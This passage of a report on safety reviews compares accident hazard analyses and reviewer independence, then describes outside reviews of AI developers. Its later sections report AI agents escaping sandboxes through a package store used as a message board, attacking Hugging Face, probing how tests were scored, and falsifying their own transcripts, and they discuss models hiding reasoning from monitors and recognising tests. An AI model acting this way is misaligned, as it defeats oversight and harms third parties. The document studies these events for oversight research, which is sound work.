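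| Procedures and practices | None gave effective protection |

The team rated the likelihood of failure as low, which the CSB considers reasonable. The team also rated the consequences as only "Low to Medium", which in Shell's guidance meant a leak of up to 2,000 pounds and some recordable injuries. That rating created little pressure to find out whether the safeguards worked.

The refinery's measurement rules were circular. They required regular readings for any equipment operating within 25°F of the Nelson curve, or within 25 pounds per square inch of it in hydrogen pressure. But without readings, nobody could tell whether the exchanger was that close.

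Specialists who reviewed the equipment for corrosion mostly used its design temperatures, even though everyone knew that deposits inside the exchangers were interfering with heat transfer. In every review from 1990 to 2008, they also described the exchanger's shell as fully lined with stainless steel, when only the hottest of its four sections was. Some of the specialists came from outside companies, and in 2008 one of these companies used temperatures from Tesoro that were lower than the design values and concluded that hydrogen attack was not a concern.

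Tesoro's teams reviewed the hazard analysis in 2001 and 2006 but did not change the 1996 entry. In 2006, they also stopped including the corrosion programme in these reviews, partly because the law did not require it.

In 2007, compliance auditors noticed a problem with the analysis when they compared it with one for another unit in the same refinery. The other unit was about half as complex, but its analysis contained four times as many scenarios and nearly 15 times as many recommendations. Tesoro responded by commissioning a completely new, line-by-line analysis, which its team carried out in February 2010, 38 days before the accident.

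The new analysis also missed hydrogen attack on the shell, the part that ruptured. The team worked from a list of assumptions dating from the 1996 study, including that leaks due to corrosion were "not credible" in equipment covered by the inspection programme, that staff inspected equipment to the refinery's standards, and that designers had chosen the right materials. Anyone who accepted all three had little reason to look for a weakened shell. But the assumptions can't fully explain the omission, because the same team listed hydrogen attack as a possible hazard for the tubes inside the exchanger.

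The February team accepted another safeguard in much the same way when it reviewed a leak during a 2009 startup and judged that unspecified "administrative controls" were in place and effective. The CSB found no controls that limited how many workers were nearby. The startup procedure called for one outside operator, but seven people were there when the exchanger ruptured, partly because the equipment leaked so often that the operator needed help.

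One commenter on the CSB's draft disputed its finding that the refinery demanded proof of danger instead of proof of safety, and asked for evidence. The CSB replied that nobody had verified the design temperatures the refinery relied on. This seems a fair answer, but verifying them might not have prevented the rupture. The CSB's computer model, which required assumptions about the deposits, suggests that the steel that ruptured had operated below the Nelson curve, where engineers believed it was safe. The hottest section had probably exceeded the curve at times, so measurements there should have led to an inspection, but inspectors can easily miss this kind of damage. The CSB therefore recommends steel that resists hydrogen attack. A test of Shell's safeguards would have revealed that they were missing, but the accident could have happened even with all of them in place.

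### How the checks failed

Reviews failed to correct these errors for different reasons. QinetiQ had the reports and did not read them. The FAA lacked important information about MCAS, and its managers overruled the experts who objected. Tesoro's auditors correctly saw that the analysis was thin, but the company ordered a longer one based on the same assumptions. More access would have helped the FAA's specialists but not QinetiQ.

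Auditors can also work carefully but check the wrong things. Haddon-Cave cites evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what staff were doing. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor who only followed the paper trail could have confirmed that Tesoro had an inspection programme and that its hazard analysis was up to date.

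In all three accidents, somebody counted a safeguard without finding out whether it would work. After the refinery accident, *Statement by CSB Chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso Commending Unanimous Board Approval* called on Washington State to require refineries to document why they believe each safeguard is effective. An entry such as "inspection programme" would then need evidence beside it, as in a safeguard trace. In 2012, Tesoro removed the list of assumptions from its own procedure. Team members can now challenge any assumption, and if the challenge is credible, the team must drop that assumption for the rest of the study.

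Design changes also caused trouble in all three cases, but repeating the analysis after a change does not always catch the problem. In 1995, Shell planned a process change that could raise the hydrogen pressure in the exchangers. It did a hazard analysis and a separate review of the change, but did not consider hydrogen attack in either. A reviewer is more likely to notice such an effect if the record already lists what would disable each safeguard, as the trace for the coding agent does.

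A company can make it harder to mark open items as closed without resolving them. The hazard log could require a name, a date and a piece of evidence before anyone changes an entry's status, and the release form could state how many entries remain open. With such a form, a QinetiQ representative would at least have known that 40% of the hazards were open when he signed.

### Accidents that never happened

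Inquiries show in unusual detail how a record failed, but they are very poor evidence of how often such failures matter. Suppose that 70% of hazard records contain untested safeguards, and that this has no effect on the accident rate. There would still be a 34% chance that three accidents picked at random all had this fault in their records. The three accidents here were not picked at random, since people choose such cases to illustrate the faults.

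Accident inquiries mostly miss the cases in which hazard analysis prevented an accident. If a reviewer had reopened H73 in 2004 and the ministry had insulated the duct, the Nimrod would have landed safely and nobody would have appointed Haddon-Cave to investigate. Similarly, outside investigators got involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a sandbox that contains its agents prompts no outside investigation. A developer could collect some of the missing cases by recording every defect that a release review found and every launch it delayed. The refinery's 2007 audit comes closer to a fair comparison than the inquiry does, because the auditors compared two analyses before anyone knew which unit would have the accident. But they could show only that one analysis was less thorough, not that the unit was more dangerous.

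Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive entry seem more obvious than it was to people working through a long list of hazards. Haddon-Cave states flatly that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. This is plausible because BAE had already identified the hazard and only had to assess it. The same claim would be much less certain for the refinery, where the industry's standard method of prediction was unreliable.

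Politics may also bias an inquiry. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the 737 MAX report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. Their senior member, Sam Graves, said that the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. This is a reason for caution about the committee's judgements of motive, but it hardly affects the finding that MCAS relied on one sensor. The Nimrod inquiry had different, formal weaknesses. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. He nevertheless considers its independence beyond doubt, because of its conclusions and because it was willing to name the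 people responsible.

### Was the method at fault?

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) apologised for failings in the "application" of the company's procedures. That wording suggests that the procedures were sound but people followed them badly. Haddon-Cave took a similar view of safety cases in general, calling them invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them, make them much shorter, and write them itself with a major role for aircrew and maintenance staff.

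Nancy Leveson, whose handbook on STPA appeared earlier, places more of the blame on the safety case itself. She argues that preparing one encourages people to look for confirming evidence. A team that has to argue an aircraft is safe will naturally collect tests the aircraft passed, and has little reason to devise one it might fail.

Haddon-Cave's own evidence gives this criticism considerable support. One fault he found in military safety cases was that the people writing them argued that a platform was safe instead of examining how hazards might make it unsafe. He called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies". He has the same worry about goal-structured notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below it. If the top box contains "the system is safe", everybody working on the diagram knows what the answer is supposed to be. Several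 of these complaints had also come up years earlier in the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, and similar misuse in different industries makes it harder to blame only the people using the method.

Defenders of safety cases have tried to reduce the bias without giving up the method. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, would replace the claim "the system is safe" with "the risks are controlled" and have the writers say where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave, who shares their views, wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" for the same reason. The new wording makes it easier to admit that H73 is open, but a team can look for evidence confirming that risks are controlled as easily as for evidence confirming that the system is safe. Kelly's other proposal seems stronger. He argues that a safety case needs someone skilled at challenging its assumptions as well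 as someone skilled at building the argument, and that the challenger is too often missing.

The refinery accident also suggests that abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias Leveson attributes to them. The refinery's teams were doing a hazard analysis, which is meant to find danger, yet they assumed that inspections worked and declared leaks not credible. Leveson may still be right that the bias is worse in safety cases, since the refinery's teams at least had the job of finding problems. Accident inquiries can't settle this. Researchers would have to ask some teams to write a safety case for a system and others to search the same system for hazards, then compare what they missed.

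Until somebody does this, a developer can at least have someone who did not write the safety case try to disprove each claim in it. For example, if the invented company's safety case claims that access keys cannot leave the sandbox, an engineer could spend a week trying to get a dummy key out and record what she tried. If there is no time for this before launch, the safety case should state that nobody has tried to get a key out.

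## Field studies of reviewers chosen and paid by those they review

An engineer might spend a week trying to get a dummy key out of the sandbox and succeed two days before launch. The launch manager may then ask her to record it as a minor finding, and she will find it harder to refuse if he also decides on her promotion. Her place in the company is only one of several parts of reviewer independence, and a reviewer can have some of them without the others.

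### The parts of independence

The invented company could choose among four kinds of reviewer for its coding agent:

| Reviewer | Who chooses her | Who pays | What she can see | Who decides what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer from another product team | Launch manager | The company | Nearly everything | The company |
| Internal auditor | The board | The company | Nearly everything | The company |
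| Consultant | The company | The company | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract names |
| Reviewer assigned by a regulator | The regulator | A fund that all developers pay into | Whatever the law makes the company show | The regulator |

A fifth part is whether the reviewer helped build what she is reviewing. A consultant who advised on the design of the upload block is poorly placed to judge it, even if she has never worked for the company.

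An outside reviewer isn't necessarily diligent, since the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft signed off reports it had not read. The conflict of interest was more direct at Boeing, whose own employees did some of the regulator's checking.

IEC's standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sets minimum levels of independence for the people who assess such a system. Engineers give the system a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which is higher the more people rely on it to prevent serious harm. The control-equipment maker Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the table that links the two scales. In simplified form:

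| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person or department |
| 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the choice depends on the company and other circumstances. An AI developer could use a similar scale, having a colleague from another team review a small update and a separate organisation review a model that might help someone build a weapon.

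Omron, another equipment maker, explains that a company's own staff can count as an "independent organization" if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. Conversely, a company without suitable staff may have to hire outsiders even when the standard requires only an independent person. The scale therefore measures how separate assessors are from the design team but does not specify who pays them. Intertek (2026), an inspection company, offers to act as the independent organization for level 3 and above. Such a firm can meet the highest grade even though it relies on its clients for future work.

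### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures a fixed set of pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

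Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

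The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- they sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning;
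- in the second year, they paid between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's figures matched the repeat measurements.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with a second measurement in both groups. These are the approximate results across all pollutants, worked out from the study's estimates:

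| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

The last row is the difference between the other two rows. It would undercount false reports if auditors had also recorded breaches that did not exist, but they had little reason to do that when the plant was their client.

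Honest mistakes would not explain the pattern of errors. For particulate matter, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Assigned auditors still reported too many readings in that range, 39% against the colleges' 14%, so the new system reduced false reporting but did not end it.

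In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports in one group with its own reports in the other, and found that the share of readings within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at the assigned plants. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the result can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

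About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group increased the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

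The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. When readings were below one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up only where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. A truthful reviewer of an AI release would likewise have little effect if the company could launch regardless of her findings.

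### Why no single change gets the credit

The assigned auditors differed from the others in who chose them, who paid them, how much they earned and whether anyone repeated their work. With only 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues could not test each change separately and still expect clear results. They also argue that some of the changes would not work on their own. If a plant still chose its auditor, central payment would not stop it from looking for a lenient one. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money and go on inventing figures.

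There is some weaker evidence about the separate effects. Reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonuses, and something else could have changed at the same time. Among auditors at the other plants, those with a client whose readings had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately.

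A developer therefore can't cite the Gujarat study as proof that paying reviewers from a common fund would be enough. Two of the changes, giving reviewers enough time and having someone repeat part of their work, could also improve a review by the developer's own staff.

Suppose the coding agent's hazard log lists 40 safeguards, and the reviewer has marked five of them as tested when they were not. If a second engineer tests eight of the 40, chosen at random, she has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. That makes the check worthwhile for a fifth of the work, particularly if the reviewer knows beforehand that someone will do it.

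The auditors in the Gujarat experiment had a fixed list of pollutants to measure, so the experiment provides good evidence about false entries in a hazard log but almost none about missing entries.

### Inspectors in supply chains

Companies that buy from factories abroad often send private inspectors to check working conditions. In 2012, inspectors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

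*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large inspection company. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the inspection than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had inspected that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

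The finding on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment but is weaker evidence. Nobody assigned the payment arrangements at random, and suppliers who pay for their own inspections may have better factories. There was also no second measurement to establish how many violations each factory really had.

The finding on returning inspectors complicates the case for using reviewers who know a system well. Short and colleagues suggest that returning inspectors look mainly at the problems they found last time and gradually adopt the managers' point of view. A reviewer who has examined three versions of the coding agent would know where its weak points used to be, and might spend her time there. The company could keep one experienced reviewer for each release and replace the others.

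Training matters as well as independence. In another analysis of supplier inspections, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when inspectors were highly trained or the programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true. In its *Competency framework for independent safety assessors*, the IET, a British engineering institution, likewise expects assessors to know the system or its field as well as to stay independent.

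### Seeing a hazard and reporting it

The Gujarat experiment and the studies of suppliers examined inspectors who look for known kinds of fault, and none of this research compared an independent hazard analysis with an in-house one. It therefore can't establish whether an independent or an in-house team would find more hazards in an AI product.

For a reviewer, two separate things have to happen before a hazard reaches the report:

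share of hazards reported = share she notices × share of those she reports

Suppose the coding agent has 100 hazards. An insider might notice 80 of them but report only 60% of those, because some would embarrass her colleagues or delay the launch. An outsider might notice 50 and report 96% of them. Both reports would contain 48 hazards.

These invented reviewers need different remedies. Letting the outsider see the network filter's source code might help her notice 70 hazards instead of 50, which would raise her total to 67. More access would do little for the insider, who needs protection from the launch manager. The insider knows of 32 hazards that she did not report, and an investigator might find them in her notes or learn of them by asking her. The outsider has no such record of the 50 hazards she never noticed.

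The reforms in Gujarat probably affected both terms. Assigning auditors removed a reason to hide bad readings, while the higher fee paid for measurements that some auditors might otherwise have skipped. A company that hires an independent outside reviewer but gives her three days for a three-week job would repeat the mistake of the cheap audits.

Researchers could plant faults in a test version of a product, give it to reviewers from inside and outside the company, and ask each reviewer for private notes as well as a signed report. Faults missing from a reviewer's notes would be those she failed to notice, and faults in her notes but not in her report would be those she held back.

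### The case for insiders

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare auditors on the company's staff, outside auditors and a mix of the two. They argue that staff auditors learn how safety procedures work in practice, can check whether problems get fixed, and can examine sensitive material without taking it off the company's secure systems. Outside auditors bring established methods and usually have more public trust, but may be able to judge only whether a safeguard looks right on paper. They may also sell consulting to the company they audit, which brings back the conflict of interest. These arguments come from professional practice, and Gomez and colleagues did not measure how many problems each kind of auditor finds.

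Insiders can also act sooner. An engineer who sees the first sketch of the sandbox can say that it should never allow uploads, and her colleagues can change the sketch in an afternoon. An outsider who arrives a week before launch may find the same fault, but by then customers may depend on a feature that needs uploads. She can ask for a delay, which the company will resist more than it would have resisted changing the sketch.

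But if the engineer helps design the sandbox, she should not review it later. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before people audit controls they recently helped design. The company may therefore need one safety specialist to advise the designers and another to review the result.

Any separate reviewer has difficulty keeping up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. Even the quick audits they describe take six to eight weeks, roughly half that interval. They suggest yearly audits for slow-changing matters, such as who has authority to stop a release, and more frequent ones for models and their fastest-changing safeguards.

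### Auditors who report to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team within the company that reports to the board of directors instead of to managers. Banks and most listed companies already divide risk management in a similar way. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement works.

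Board members work part-time and depend on executives to tell them about risks, and the executives may leave out what the board would not like to hear. Under the proposal, which is meant to address this, a chief risk officer would tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that assessment. The head of internal audit might report, for example, that the tests omitted an important capability or that the people who trained the model also interpreted the results.

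Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework or only completes the paperwork. Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to them. If the launch manager tried to play down her finding, the engineer with the dummy key could then go to the auditors without revealing company secrets to an outsider.

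Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had such a team at the time. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI has since pushed companies in this direction. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify whether that person should be an employee or an outsider.

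Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow releases down and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. He therefore wants outside reviewers as well, and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary.

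Reporting to the board protects the reviewer only from the managers. If the board is as eager to launch as the managers are, it can read about the dummy key, accept the risk and tell nobody outside the company.

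## Outside reviews of AI developers' own assessments, 2025–2026

A board that wants to launch will find it harder to hide a bad finding if an outsider has seen the same evidence and can publish. Since August 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly shown unpublished versions of its risk assessments to the nonprofit METR and let METR comment on them publicly. OpenAI brought in METR after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

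### A first review of Anthropic

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own, against its wishes, and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of exchanges with Anthropic. METR read the full report, the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, several of which concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave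 it out, which would hide those signs from the monitors.

Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for the evidence behind this answer, Anthropic's staff went back to their own records, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the company's report.

METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had spoken to only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model.

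METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the models under review, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It mainly objected to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that recognising a test may be a simple task, and that a model might learn to do that, or to conceal a motive, without writing out its reasoning. If so, the alignment tests would be less reassuring than Anthropic thought.

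### Agreement on weaker grounds

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the draft of 11 February and the other a revision of 3 March. According to the second version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the risk was again very low but not negligible. But METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

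METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested the assessment might have missed more. The model cheated in over 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of long programming tasks.

The public report did not include some of what METR learned. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published score indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

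METR's second big objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Two months later METR examined that survey more closely, because Anthropic's February risk report also used it as evidence in a section about models that automate research.

The key question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody expected the model to reach the threshold, even though few people would call a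 40% chance very low.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees gave more worrying answers at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers implied a low risk.

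Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 survey respondents believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR had also written that all five changed their answers. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the correct count was 15 out of 16. One answer hardly changes the estimate of risk, but METR corrected the error only after further correspondence, which suggests that a single outside review can easily miss such errors.

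METR would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating research in a dangerous field. The March review also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

Nobody has such evidence at the time of a release decision. A reviewer before launch would have had to judge the survey and whatever else Anthropic could show her. In that position, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rejected the conclusion. Its agreement in May therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it released the model.

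### What Anthropic changed

| | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished material METR saw | Full report, internal review, test data, checklist answers | Full report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, but only with outside evidence |
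| Main objection | The model might hide simple motives | The tests may not catch a model that recognises them | The survey cannot show that the risk is very low |
| Effect of revisions on METR's objections | Total fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped 8 | METR dropped 2 in advance |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential material | Redactions and a veto | Redactions and a veto |

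The falling number of objections is a sign that Anthropic took the reviews seriously, but it doesn't measure safety. Several of the objections METR dropped in March concerned unclear or unsupported sentences, which a company can fix by rewriting. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its employees' sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, instead of 10%. That would change a safeguard, but in a count of objections it has no more weight than a rewritten sentence.

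In May, METR dropped two objections from its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. It also published the original review and recommended that readers use the original. This was wise, because readers would not learn from the updated review's main findings that the published survey result had been wrong.

The veto was probably less serious than it sounds. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR made no changes to the May review at Anthropic's request, and in March it reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

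The review's scope was a more serious limitation. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it had little chance of noticing that the filter was off on the contractor platforms. According to Constantin, the filter stayed off until April, the month METR finished its work.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review for the August report. thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so, though METR staff did review the misalignment section. MCNAIR has since reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

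### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages, then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. On the same day, METR published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which it had carried out with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

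| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | May to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Models involved | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, at about 95% and 5% of the agents |
| Motive for the attack | Mainly to look up solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Earlier incidents in training | Agents left messages and reached the internet in May | Out of scope |
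| Causes in training | Training rewarded some forms of cheating | Out of scope |
| Safeguards | Those on public products would have detected the behaviour | Out of scope |

The two accounts agree on the main events, but their agreement is limited confirmation because both depend on records that OpenAI collected, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when it wrote its own report.

OpenAI and the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions as a primary driver. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the right answers and mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained an answer legitimately, but OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI describes this mistaken belief too, so the two accounts differ in emphasis. The difference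 matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has them.

The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They also examined whether the agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. Agents had researched how to do this and had falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

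That finding is relevant to every record a release review uses. An auditor who checks a sandbox relies on logs of what the agent did, so if the agent can alter the logs, one fault can compromise both the sandbox and the evidence about it. The invented company should therefore list "agent edits the transcript" among the things that would disable its monitors.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

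The most damaging details about OpenAI's own conduct come from OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
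- On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the routes they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- By 8 July, agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Staff on call knew about the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. In STPA's terms, feedback did not reach the controller who needed it. A shared hazard log could have helped. If someone had entered "agents communicate through the package store" in May, with an owner and an open action, the July responders would have had a reason to ask whether rebuilding the store had removed the hazard or only erased the messages.

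OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not check this part of OpenAI's account because the effectiveness of its safeguards was outside their agreed scope.

### What the investigators could not see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it themselves.

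METR's investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection tends to include agents whose misconduct someone has already recognised. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. They then tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to a transcript, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR revised its report considerably after both return visits, so a report based on the original two-day visit would have been a good deal worse.

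More transcripts also meant less time for each. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. Using another developer's model would have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to give it access to confidential data.

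Agents may also have had a chance to change the messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the package store. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but they had no transcripts from the days when it would have been easiest.

The terms did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the question that would help most with the next model. METR has asked for broader terms in principle. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to test what happens when parts of that data are removed. OpenAI did its own search and found that cheating by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. No outsider has published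 a check of that result.

METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Even unpaid reviewers can feel pressure if they need a company's permission to return. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but disclose that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and editing.

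### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the evaluators may watch training, talk to staff and study how Anthropic builds and releases its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later signed agreements with four organisations.

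| | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By Anthropic | By OpenAI |
| Pay | Anthropic pays directly | No terms reported, but METR's standard policy is to take no payment |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Varies with the task, and may include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and staff discussions |
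| Publication | Reporting standards not yet settled | Reports to follow |

Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership dating from December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract if it wrote a harsh report, so its position is in one respect worse than that of pollution auditors in Gujarat who were chosen and paid by the plants they audited.

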